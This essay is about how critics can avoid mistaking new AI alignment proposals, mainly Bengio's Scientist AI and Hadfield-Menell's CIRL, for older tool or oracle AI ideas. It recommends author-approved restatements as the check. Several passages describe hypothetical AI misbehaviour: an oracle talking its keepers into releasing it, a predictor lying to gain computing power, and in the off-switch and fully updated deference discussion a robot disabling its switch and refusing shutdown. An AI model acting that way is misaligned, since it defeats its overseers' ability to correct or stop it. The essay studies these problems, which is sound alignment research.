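# How critics can check that they have not mistaken a new AI alignment proposal for an older idea

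## How new alignment proposals come to be read as older ideas

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment proposals may be plans, training methods or theoretical frameworks. Some appear as formal papers and many as posts on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the field's early discussion took place. When a new proposal looks like one that critics there argued over years ago, they tend to point this out and repeat the objection they think refuted the older idea.

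Treating a new proposal as an older idea saves critics a lot of work, but sometimes leads them to the wrong verdict. Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a useful case for learning to tell when this happens. Since 2023, readers have classed it as a return of "tool AI", an idea with a well-known objection, and Bengio has kept revising the proposal in public.

### Tool AI, oracle AI and the standard objection

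The earlier idea is oracle AI, a very capable system that can act on the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways of controlling such a system and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. For instance, the oracle might persuade its keepers to let it out.

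In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a nonprofit that worked on making advanced AI safe. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. In Karnofsky's account, an agent and a tool both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person to read. Because the tool has no instruction to bring about an outcome, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

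Holden Karnofsky also argued that a tool was not an oracle. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was an AI with a utility function (a score for outcomes that it tries to maximise), and people either trapped it in a box or designed it to "wish" to be helpful. A tool had no wishes to contain or design. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute was not persuaded. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he treated tool AI itself as a version of the older idea, renaming it a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" and discussing it under that name.

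Yudkowsky had a substantive reason for doing this. He argued that "show the user a plan" is simple in English, but a programmer who tries to write it as mathematics ends up with a program that models the user and chooses explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and removes the disease at no cost.

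But the lasting objection to tool AI is that such systems are easy to turn into agents and that people will be under pressure to do so. If the two programs differ only in their last step, as Karnofsky describes them, anyone who has the tool is one step from having the agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short LessWrong post, adds that the tool might recommend the change. Someone who asks for the best plan to reach a goal wants one that makes good use of the available resources, and the AI is one of the most effective of these.

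In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 and revised since, the essayist Gwern gave the fullest account of the pressure to remove people from automated decisions. Part of that pressure is economic, because firms and armies that remove the human step will outpace those that keep it. A person who has to approve each decision slows the whole process, and the delay matters more as the machine gets faster. If people account for half the time a trading system takes to decide, no improvement in the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast. In general, if they account for a fraction *h* of the time, the speed-up can never exceed 1/*h*.

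Gwern's other, more ambitious argument is about intelligence. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next will learn more than one that passively takes in a fixed dataset. Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose only to report its conclusions, so it can match any tool, and it will do better wherever acting helps. He grants that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when not to act. If he is right, supporters of a ban on agents would have to give up both speed and understanding, and few would keep to the ban.

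Karnofsky anticipated some of this. In the part of his essay that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he considered the claim that developers would build agents to win a race for power. He replied that people that reckless would not use anybody's safety theory either, so the remedy was security against them. That is a fair answer to an organisation promoting safety theory, but it does little for someone who wants tool AI to be the world's long-term arrangement, and people still raise the objection. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates it for current systems. It argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and that companies want agents because their customers do.

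### What Scientist AI is

Scientist AI is a proposal to train an AI to predict what is true, without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. Bengio sketched it in a May 2023 blog post, *AI Scientists*, and developed it with co-authors in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). He later founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. Given a statement and some context, the system would return a probability that the statement is true. For most human writing, its training data would record only that somebody made a claim, so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of writing like them. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. He expects it to suggest hypotheses to scientists and to serve as a guardrail for other AIs. When another AI proposes an action,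 Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if that chance was too high. He also hopes to build safe agents on the same foundation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version and adds a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous aims of its own.

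### How readers classified it

Bengio published his post on 7 May 2023, and the next day a LessWrong user copied it to the forum. In a short preface, the user described the idea as very similar in structure to historical tool AI proposals and recommended Gwern's essay as the best response to such proposals. A commenter thought Bengio held roughly the position Karnofsky had held ten years earlier, and hoped the same arguments would persuade Bengio to change his mind.

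Given the text they had, these readers were largely right to match Bengio's proposal to the older idea. Bengio argued in 2023 that an AI which only builds theories and answers questions can be immensely useful without acting in the world, and that people who keep to such systems need not solve the alignment problem. Humans would ask the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Karnofsky could have agreed with most of this. Bengio also recommended banning powerful autonomous systems unless someone proved them safe. Gwern expects competition to weaken this kind of restraint.

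One commenter on the same thread asked whether the AI was meant to be safe because it couldn't act or because it had no drive to cause harm, which the label didn't make clear. Gwern's economic argument is a strong objection to a design that relies on inability, because users can supply the missing ability. A design that relies on the AI having no such drive has a further safeguard, and critics would need to show why that fails too.

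A longer reply, also from 2023, went through Bengio's post section by section. Its author found the idea similar in spirit to tool AI, oracle AI and "simulators", a view of language models as systems that imitate many characters without being any of them. The author thought all of these ideas were open to misuse, since people with poor ethics could do great harm with an obedient and knowledgeable tool. That is a serious worry, but it differs from the objection Gwern drew from the same older idea that year.

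Bengio has since rewritten the 2023 post. In the current version, he separates an "AI Scientist", which generates theories, from an "AI Agent", a second network that learns from the first, answers questions and can direct actions towards a goal. The new version also includes the guardrail. A critic who follows an old link today will therefore find a different proposal from the one readers classified in 2023, and a match that was accurate then may no longer be accurate.

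By 2025 some of the criticism had become more specific. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic acknowledged that the paper addressed objections to oracle AI, but found its responses incomplete and doubted that the approach gave any assurance of safety. The person who replied distinguished their own view from Bengio's and argued from the training method that a training signal is more likely to create a dangerous agent the more it depends on outcomes. Both commenters were discussing the proposal itself. A later forum post, written after LawZero was founded, relied partly on the proposal's resemblance to tool AI. Its author cited Yudkowsky's arguments against tool AI from more than a decade before and felt sure that other safety researchers had already told Bengio why his plan would fail. But most of the post makes specific objections, including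 that a system cannot learn what causes what without running experiments. That objection is similar to Gwern's point about intelligence, and it deserves an answer whether or not the proposal resembles tool AI.

Bengio accepts some of the blame for the confusion. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in April 2026, he told the host, Robert Wiblin, that his way of communicating the idea "could have been better". He had focused on predictors without goals, which he said people could use as "safe oracles", while the world was asking for agents.

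### False matches and missed matches

A critic makes a false match by treating a proposal as an older idea when the two differ in a way that affects the verdict. Every proposal differs from its predecessors somehow, but most of the differences don't affect the verdict. Suppose a critic rejects the 2026 version of Scientist AI solely because people will eventually connect it to the internet and let it act. This critic has assumed that the design is safe only while it cannot act. Bengio and colleagues do not assume this, and they state that their guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agent. The rejection might still be correct, but the critic's reason applies to a different design.

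A critic misses a match by treating a proposal as new when the objections to an older idea still defeat it. Suppose the theorem in the 2026 paper impresses a reviewer, who recommends Scientist AI as the basis for national policy without asking whether a predictor trained on a fixed dataset can keep up with agents that gather their own data. If Gwern is right that it can't, the policy would fail even if the theorem is sound, for a reason published a decade earlier.

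Critics can reasonably defend matching new proposals to older ideas quickly. LessWrong describes oracle AI as "a regularly proposed solution", and a reader who has met an idea many times can fairly treat a strong resemblance as evidence that it has come up again. Critics also have limited time, and a small group cannot give every proposal a full hearing. When Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute had published practically nothing on tool AI, Yudkowsky answered by listing other things that respectable people considered the obvious solution. Ray Kurzweil favoured merging humans with machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber favoured AIs that value a certain kind of complexity, and several more writers had each called the institute silly for overlooking a different answer.

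Yudkowsky also complained that when he explained to would-be designers how their systems would go wrong, most replied that of course they had not meant *that*. This is a problem for anyone who thinks critics can avoid misreadings simply by asking a proposal's authors, because an author who can always retreat to an unstated better version will never lose an argument. Yudkowsky preferred to make his case to a neutral judge.

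The best argument for quick matching is that an old objection can still apply to a new design. Gwern's economic argument applies however the tool was trained, as long as a human slows the process and a competitor is willing to do without the human. A reader who mistook Scientist AI for tool AI in 2023, and so read Gwern's essay, would have found a question that Bengio did need to answer. By the time of the podcast, he had begun work on an agentic version.

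### Three questions that critics run together

A critic who says "This is just tool AI" is usually answering three questions at once: whether the proposal is the same idea, whether the old objection still applies, and whether the proposal is any good. The critic can be right on one question and wrong on another, as is the case with Scientist AI.

The proposal by Bengio and colleagues resembles Karnofsky's tool more closely than it resembles a boxed oracle. They distinguish their work from earlier attempts to contain a finished superintelligence, and Karnofsky drew much the same distinction in 2012. But he more or less took the absence of goals for granted, because the software he knew had none. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, think that training a system on human writing and then training it to please human raters plausibly gives it goals that nobody specified, and they propose a different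 way of training to prevent this. Their proposal is plainly more than Karnofsky's idea under a new name, though establishing how much the two differ formally would require a closer comparison.

Only some parts of the old objection clearly still apply. The claim that predictors are easy to convert into agents holds, and Bengio now relies on it. As he explained to Wiblin, one can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal while meeting a safety goal, and then choose actions based on the answers. He believes the resulting agent can keep the predictor's guarantees, but this is still disputed. Gwern's claim about intelligence also remains open, since his argument implies that a pure predictor would fall behind, while Bengio expects his system to be at least as capable as its rivals. The misuse objection from 2023 still applies in full, because the 2026 paper excludes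 deliberate misuse from its scope and Bengio acknowledges that somebody could remove the guardrail.

None of this settles whether Scientist AI is a good proposal, since it could be new and still fail. The step that turns raw text into labelled claims has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm, and by the spring of 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million for a method whose full-scale version would cost billions. An old idea can also be worth funding. In a forum exchange about another proposal for a pure predictor, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a participant pointed out that anyone able to build aligned systems could probably build misaligned ones by the same methods. Because this danger applied to every proposal, the participant said, it was "hardly an argument against a line of alignment investigation". That seems right, because an objection that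 counts equally against every proposal gives no reason to choose one over another, though it may be a reason to worry about them all.

Four checks can help a critic decide whether a proposal is the same as an older idea and whether the objection to that idea still applies, though they do much less to show whether the proposal is any good. The critic can write a restatement, a short summary of the proposal, and correct it until the authors accept it. The critic can list separating predictions, checkable claims that should be true if the proposal is what its authors describe and false if it is only the older idea. The two sides can look for cruxes, claims that would change someone's overall verdict if they changed their mind about them. And the critic can take an ideological Turing test, which means arguing for the proposal well enough that its supporters cannot tell the critic from one of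 their own.

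## Restating a proposal until its authors accept the summary

Critics who mistake a new proposal for an older idea have often misread it, and the most direct way to find a misreading is to show the authors their summary of the proposal. The rule behind this check is more than seventy years old and comes from psychotherapy, where it had a somewhat different purpose.

### Rogers, Rapoport and Dennett

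The American psychologist Carl Rogers proposed the rule in the early 1950s as an experiment for people in the middle of an argument. They should stop and agree that nobody may make a point of their own before restating the previous speaker's ideas and feelings "accurately, and to that speaker's satisfaction" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2025). The requirement to satisfy the speaker matters most for a critic, because it makes the person being summarised the judge of the summary.

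Rogers thought that the main obstacle to communication was people's urge to approve or disapprove of a statement immediately, from their own point of view and often before they have understood it. In *Barriers and Gateways to Communication* (Rogers and Roethlisberger, 1991), a reprint of a 1952 article, he warns that restating an opponent's view is extremely hard, and that people who manage it will have to revise their own comments drastically. He also imagines a neutral group that visits two countries in a dispute, revises its summary of each side's views until that side agrees with it, and then distributes both summaries widely. A critic of an alignment proposal can do something similar in writing.

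The game theorist Anatol Rapoport adapted the idea for debates in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960). According to the encyclopedia article *Rogerian argument*, he named three strategies of persuasion after Pavlov, Freud and Rogers. His chapter "The Assurance of Understanding" is followed by "The Region of Validity", his phrase for the conditions under which an opponent's claim would be true. Critics of alignment proposals need the second idea as much as the first, because most proposals would work under some conditions, and a critic who can't name them probably hasn't understood the proposal.

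The best-known version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, and The Marginalian (2014) reprints it. Dennett tells critics to begin by expressing the target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." They should then list points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mention anything they have learned from the target before they criticise. Dennett called these steps Rapoport's rules, but in a footnote that RationalWiki reproduces in *Rapoport's Rules*, he says he worded them himself from memory of a lost correspondence. He adds that Rapoport credited the first rule to Rogers.

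Dennett wants the target to prefer the critic's summary to their own version, whereas Rogers wanted the speaker only to be satisfied with it. Dennett admits in an online lesson, *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, that "You can't always get that". Rogers's standard is also better for checking a match, because a critic who tries to improve on the authors' wording may repair a gap in the proposal without noticing, and will then assess a plan that nobody has put forward. Dennett's second and third steps serve other purposes. He values the rules partly because they make the target more receptive to criticism, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The Ethics of Argument* (2026), suggests that the most natural defence of them is that they show respect. Those are good reasons to follow the two steps, but a critic can leave them out without weakening the test for a misreading.

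### The procedure

For an alignment proposal, a critic can proceed as follows:

1. State the problem that the authors want to solve.
2. Describe the mechanism, meaning what people would build or train and why this should make the system safer.
3. List the assumptions that have to hold for the mechanism to work.
4. State what the authors do not claim.
5. Name the older idea and explain in one sentence how the proposal differs from it.
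6. Send the text to the authors and ask what is wrong or missing.
7. Revise it, send it again if the changes are substantial, and record the date, the wording that the authors accepted and anything they still dispute.

In step 6, the critic should ask what errors the summary contains. If the critic asks whether the summary is fair, a polite author will often say yes even if it is only roughly right. Accepting a summary doesn't commit either side to agreeing with the other. Rogers made this point about labour disputes, where he hoped each side could state the other's case accurately without approving of it.

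The written record shows which version the authors accepted, which matters when they keep revising a proposal, as Bengio has. It also helps when authors retreat to a better version they haven't stated, which Yudkowsky complained about. Authors can still change their minds after accepting a list of assumptions, but others can then see that the proposal has changed.

Skipping step 5, the sentence about how the proposal differs from the older idea, would defeat the purpose of the check. Authors accept a summary if it is true of their proposal, and a vague summary can be true of the older idea as well. For example, the critic may read the summary as a description of tool AI while the authors read it as a description of their own design. The critic then still mistakes the proposal for the older idea, and can now cite the authors' approval. A sentence about the difference prevents this because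 the critic has to write down a comparison they would otherwise make silently.

### Wiblin's summary and Bengio's correction

When Robert Wiblin interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, he kept paraphrasing the proposal and asking whether he had understood it. This was close to the procedure described here, though he did not set out to follow it.

About 21 minutes into the conversation, Wiblin described Scientist AI as he had heard it nine or twelve months earlier. The core idea was that the system is not an agent. It would be like a weather-forecasting model, which has no preference about the weather, and its design would also prevent it from taking actions. He asked whether this was still central, and said he now suspected that the proposal was more compatible with agency than people had realized.

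Bengio confirmed the suspicion and took part of the blame for how he had presented the idea. He explained that his team planned to use the predictor first as a guardrail and then to build an "agentic Scientist AI" on the same principles.

Wiblin's old summary was that the system would not care what happened in the world and would be unable to act. Bengio still holds the first claim about the predictor. The second claim, which makes Scientist AI look like tool AI, is not part of his plan for the whole system.

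The summary was nevertheless a reasonable reading of what Bengio and his co-authors had published. In the abstract of their 2025 paper, they proposed "a non-agentic AI system". They titled the opening section "Highly effective AI without agency", and the first use they listed was as a tool for human scientists. Five weeks before the interview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analysed agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", roughly the actions available to a system, and proposed limiting the last two. A reader could easily conclude from this that the system is safe partly because it cannot do much.

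There was also evidence for the other interpretation. Bengio opened an earlier talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, by describing non-agentic AI as the start of a path towards safe agents, although the talk's published summary mentions only the non-agentic part. Asking him one question settled what he intended, which more reading might not have done.

Wiblin's next question was even more useful. He recalled the old criticism that an oracle would be too easy to turn into an agent, and asked whether the idea was to do roughly that on purpose, while keeping some of the original model's safety. "Yes, exactly," Bengio replied. A critic can still dispute whether the agent would stay safe, but after this exchange the critic is at least disputing something Bengio believes.

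An author may approve a summary that is incomplete. Earlier in the interview, Wiblin described the training as using what people say to predict a set of statements already established as true. Bengio said "That's right", and then spent several minutes explaining what the summary left out. A critic who stopped listening at "That's right" would have recorded the wrong training method with Bengio's apparent approval. Bengio pointed out that most questions about people and society have no established truths to predict. The system would have to explain why people say what they say, which would require estimating whether each claim is true. More than an hour later, he added that verified facts are included mainly to teach the system a form of statement that refers to the world and not to what somebody said. Users could then ask questions about psychology or politics in the same form.

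Bengio's flat rejections were often more informative. When Wiblin asked whether one could convert an existing model into a Scientist AI by reinforcement learning (training that rewards a system for the results of its behaviour), Bengio said no and gave the clearest explanation in the interview of how his proposal differs from oracle AI. He said earlier researchers had assumed they would have to train an oracle by rewarding it for good predictions in the future. Such an oracle might lie today to get more computing power, or to make the world simpler and so easier to predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Bengio's team would train the predictor only on how well it explains existing data, so that it gains nothing from changing the world.

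In the post that introduces the episode, Wiblin gave his readers the corrected version.

### A weak and a strong restatement

Suppose a critic believes that Scientist AI is tool AI under another name, and sends Bengio this summary:

> Scientist AI makes honest predictions about the world and has no goals of its own, so it is safer than an AI agent.

Bengio would probably accept this summary. In the press release for the 2026 paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, LawZero describes the system in very similar terms. But the critic would learn nothing from Bengio's approval, because Karnofsky could have described his tool the same way in 2012, and the summary leaves open whether the system is safe because of how people train it or because it cannot act.

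A stronger restatement takes longer to write:

> Training an AI to imitate people, and then to please them, can give it goals that nobody chose. Bengio and colleagues instead propose Scientist AI, a predictor trained to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. They would label most text as something that a person claimed, so that the predictor learns to explain claims rather than repeat them. They would never adjust the predictor according to what happens after people use its answers. They assume that dangerous predictors are rare among those that fit the data about equally well, and that training does not strongly favour the dangerous ones. They do not claim to prevent deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, and their proof does not cover agents built from the predictor. Tool AI assumes that the AI has no goals and leaves people to act, whereas Scientist AI relies on a different kind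 of training to prevent goals, and its designers intend to build agents from it.

A critic who thinks the design is safe only while it cannot act could not honestly write the last sentence. They would have to write something like "As with tool AI, the system is safe because it cannot act", and Bengio would cross it out. This is more or less what happened in the interview. Wiblin's old summary was wrong, but it was more useful than a vague, true one because it was specific enough for Bengio to correct.

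The sentence about assumptions can expose a different kind of error. Someone who has heard that the 2026 paper contains a safety theorem might write that Bengio has proved Scientist AI safe. What Bengio and colleagues prove is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they satisfy the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If at most one predictor in a million were dangerous in any group, and training could make dangerous ones up to a hundred times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in ten thousand. These numbers are illustrative, as the paper gives no measured values. Bengio and colleagues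 argue that, under stated conditions, both quantities should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards them. A restatement should keep this argument separate from the theorem.

The summary should state the limits of the claim as carefully as the claim itself. Bengio and colleagues measure safety against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so their theorem doesn't protect against dangers that the data don't reveal. They also exclude malicious queries and interactions among several predictors. A critic who includes these limits avoids refuting a broader claim than they made, and can then argue that their actual claim is too narrow to matter.

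Bengio has distinguished Scientist AI from oracle AI in two compatible ways. In the 2026 paper he contrasts his method with containing a finished superintelligence, and in the interview he contrasts it with rewarding future accuracy. Neither contrast shows how Scientist AI differs from Karnofsky's tool AI, which was not a boxed superintelligence and which Karnofsky did not propose to train by reward. A critic with tool AI in mind has to draft that comparison and ask Bengio about it.

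### Whether paraphrasing improves accuracy

Rogers expected people who followed his rule to become calmer and disagree less. Researchers have since tested paraphrasing in experiments, but they have mostly measured how being paraphrased makes the speaker feel.

*Active Listening In Peer Interviews* (2010) describes interviews with 180 undergraduates about comprehensive examinations. When a student gave an opinion, the interviewer either paraphrased it or just acknowledged it. Students liked the paraphrasing interviewers more, but were no more satisfied with the conversation and did not feel better understood.

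Weger, Bell and colleagues got a more favourable result in *The Relative Effectiveness of Active Listening in Initial Interactions* (2014). People who received active listening tended to feel more understood than those who received advice or simple acknowledgement. The results may differ because the 2010 experiment tested paraphrasing alone, which is only one part of active listening.

Even the favourable result does not show that the listeners understood more, because these researchers asked about impressions instead of comparing each paraphrase with what the speaker meant. Impressions are a poor substitute for that comparison. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Listening Gap* describes five experiments, using recorded video calls, in which listeners often let their attention wander but pretended to be listening, and speakers frequently believed them.

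These experiments therefore give a critic little reason to trust an author who reports feeling understood. Dennett's favourite example has the same weakness. He sent the philosopher Robert Kane a draft chapter criticising Kane's theory of free will. Kane replied that the treatment was "extensive and generally fair", and Dennett treasured the letter. Kane plainly felt that Dennett had taken him seriously. But he identifies no errors in the part of the letter that Dennett quotes, so a reader can't tell whether Dennett had made none or Kane was too pleased to list them.

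When a critic writes out a restatement and asks the proposal's authors to look for mistakes, they can check it line by line. This seems likely to improve accuracy, and Bengio's corrections are an example, but one interview with a well-prepared host is weak evidence. A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Critics could summarise a proposal before and after hearing from its authors, and independent experts could count the errors without knowing which version they were reading.

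The communication textbook excerpt *Paraphrasing and Clarifying* recommends spoken paraphrasing as a check on accuracy, but warns that people can find it annoying or contrived when listeners overuse it, and that it can lead to awkward silences. An author would probably find one careful written summary easier to deal with than repeated paraphrasing in conversation.

### How much time it takes

The documented cases suggest that checking a summary takes authors very little time. Bengio corrected Wiblin's account of agency in his first reply, and that part of the interview, including a discussion of the mathematics, lasted eleven minutes. Kane had to read a full chapter, which must have taken longer, though Dennett doesn't say how long.

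Reviewing a restatement of about 150 words might take an author ten to thirty minutes per round, and less than an hour for two rounds. A critic who has already read the proposal might need two or three hours to write and revise the summary. Reading the 2026 paper, which has around forty pages and a lot of mathematics, could easily take another day. Waiting for a reply may take longer than the work itself. Wiblin had his old summary in mind for most of a year before he got the chance to ask about it.

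Researchers with a well-known proposal cannot check every critic's summary, but they can publish one set of corrections for everyone. Bengio's answer to Wiblin is now available to anyone about to make the same mistake. Critics should look for such answers before asking for another.

In a commentary printed with the 1991 reprint of Rogers and Roethlisberger's article, the management scholar John Gabarro describes two problems that more time would not solve. The first is that understanding alone cannot resolve a conflict. Bengio and a critic could agree on every word of a restatement and still disagree about whether the agent would be safe. The second is that people who depend on someone more powerful may say only what that person wants to hear. An author who needs a reviewer's approval has a similar reason to accept a mediocre summary, particularly a flattering one. Reviewers can reduce this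 pressure by asking for corrections before they reach a verdict and by making clear that many corrections will not count against the proposal.

The critic also has to decide whose acceptance counts. Bengio could speak for himself in the interview, but the 2026 paper has sixteen authors, and his approval of a summary would not show that the other fifteen understand the proposal the same way.

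## When authors disagree or are not asked: the dispute over CIRL

Bengio could speak for his own proposal, but a critic who asked what cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) was for might have got different answers from different coauthors. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the CIRL paper, regards it as a language for analysing alignment problems. Stuart Russell, his much better-known coauthor, has promoted it as the basis for building safe machines. Critics on LessWrong mostly responded to Russell's view, and many of them applied their objections to Hadfield-Menell's as well.

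### How CIRL works

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game, CIRL, between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these as it watches the human act. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a person's goals from behaviour, but it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them, whereas the human in CIRL has a reason to teach the robot.

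In the paper's example, a human and a robot make staples and paperclips. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot learns that she prefers staples but not by how little, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but a robot that expects her to teach will make 50 of each, worth 50.

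The same four researchers used this model to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse, the robot can act at once and bypass the person, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, which the robot does not know, and let switching off be worth zero. If the person always chooses correctly, then:

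incentive to wait = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose, for example, that the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

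This result depends on the person's judgement. If she chooses wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth only 3, and if her error rate is above 40%, the robot does better by acting at once. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good will stop deferring to her once her error rate passes 1%. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

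### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about *U* only by letting the person choose. A capable machine could also learn by reading, watching people or asking them questions, so it could disable the switch, learn what the person wants and then decide. If learning took no time or effort, the robot in the example above would get 6 this way, as much as it gets by waiting for a perfect judge and twice as much as it gets by waiting for one who errs 30% of the time. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason left to defer. A machine that foresees this also has a reason to protect itself now. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, named this the problem of fully updated deference.

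The problem matters mainly because the machine may learn the wrong goals. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines such a machine. Its designers meant it to serve human preferences, but it assumes that people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. When they try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour and carries on.

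The post includes responses from Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell thought the MIRI argument rested on a misunderstanding of the proposal. He argued that a machine could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero at the start. If it started with a broad range of possible goals, it would act cautiously, ask permission and go on observing. Yudkowsky replied that the machine stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also doubted that any learning rule people know how to write would end up near human values.

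Whether fully updated deference is a flaw therefore depends partly on how badly the learning can go wrong. Rohin Shah, who studied at Russell's research centre, has argued that a machine with the right starting assumptions should sometimes refuse to shut down, much as good parents would ignore a toddler who wished them dead during a tantrum. But he also thinks that small errors in those assumptions might cause a catastrophe, and that nobody knows how to get the assumptions exactly right.

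A critic who raises this objection is repeating one that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in the conclusion of the off-switch paper. They call it an important limitation that the switch is the robot's only source of information, and note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch first and decide later.

### The argument between Hadfield-Menell and Habryka

About a decade after the two papers, Hadfield-Menell, by then at MIT, spent several days arguing on Twitter with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell had complained that the site's community drove away trained researchers. His first example was an economist he would not name. Habryka would not accept the story without a link, so Hadfield-Menell offered his own experience with CIRL.

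He said he had meant CIRL as a precise way to describe a class of alignment problems and compare ideas about them, and had never thought it solved alignment. For ten years, people from the LessWrong community had sought him out at conferences, and even at his lab, to persuade him that it did not.

Habryka answered that Russell had presented CIRL as solving large parts of the problem and as the framework in which people should develop AI. He thought it natural for critics to respond to Russell, the more prominent coauthor, who had written a popular book on the subject. He also said that LessWrong had not ignored the idea and that, by his count, the site had more than 100 posts and 500 comments about it. He searched there for a comment in which Hadfield-Menell corrected the misreading, but found none. Hadfield-Menell agreed that he had never posted on the site and said he had expected a hostile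 reception.

Habryka said he had spent more than 50 hours on CIRL, including reading the paper more than five times and discussing it with Shah and others for more than 30 hours. Hadfield-Menell was sure he had spent a similar amount of time explaining it to people from LessWrong. Both were estimating from memory during a quarrel. But even if each had spent only half the time he claimed, together they had spent at least a working week on the paper and still disagreed about what it was for.

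Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student at the same centre, supported parts of both accounts. Hadfield-Menell had explained the intended reading to him several times, starting in about 2017, and Chan regretted never writing it up. He suspected that most LessWrong commenters had not read the paper. But he remembered people at Russell's own centre who took CIRL for an algorithm, and many academic papers treated it as one. Peer reviewers harshly criticised a later paper on the framework because they judged it as an algorithm. This is hard to reconcile with Hadfield-Menell's claim that other academics understood the idea easily.

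The two men later came close to an agreement. Habryka suggested that they each try to paraphrase the other's position to the other's satisfaction. Hadfield-Menell instead explained his field's norms for judging papers. Habryka then wrote a long summary of where things stood. He had talked the matter over with Daniel Filan, another former student at the centre, and now saw something in the off-switch paper that he had missed. He agreed that Hadfield-Menell's intended use of CIRL had received little attention, and thought this was sad. But he began the summary by disputing how widely academics follow the norms Hadfield-Menell had described. Hadfield-Menell replied that because of this opening he had not read the rest and would not.

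### What the texts support

The 2016 paper mostly supports Hadfield-Menell. In the abstract, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer "a formal definition of the value alignment problem", and later call CIRL a framework for designing algorithms and analysing incentives. They show how to calculate the best pair of strategies for the two players, but warn that this is not the same as solving the game, because the calculation assumes somebody can program the human as well as the robot. Habryka himself called the paper "quite measured".

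The CIRL paper does give some support to the other reading. Its closing sentence recommends machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", and a reader who already knew Russell's views could take CIRL for the first design of such a machine. In the off-switch paper, the same authors argue that CIRL naturally gives machines an incentive to accept correction. Some of them later developed methods for solving larger versions of the game, as in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018). Finding a better way to solve a CIRL game is not the same as claiming to have solved alignment, but outsiders understandably thought of CIRL as something to run.

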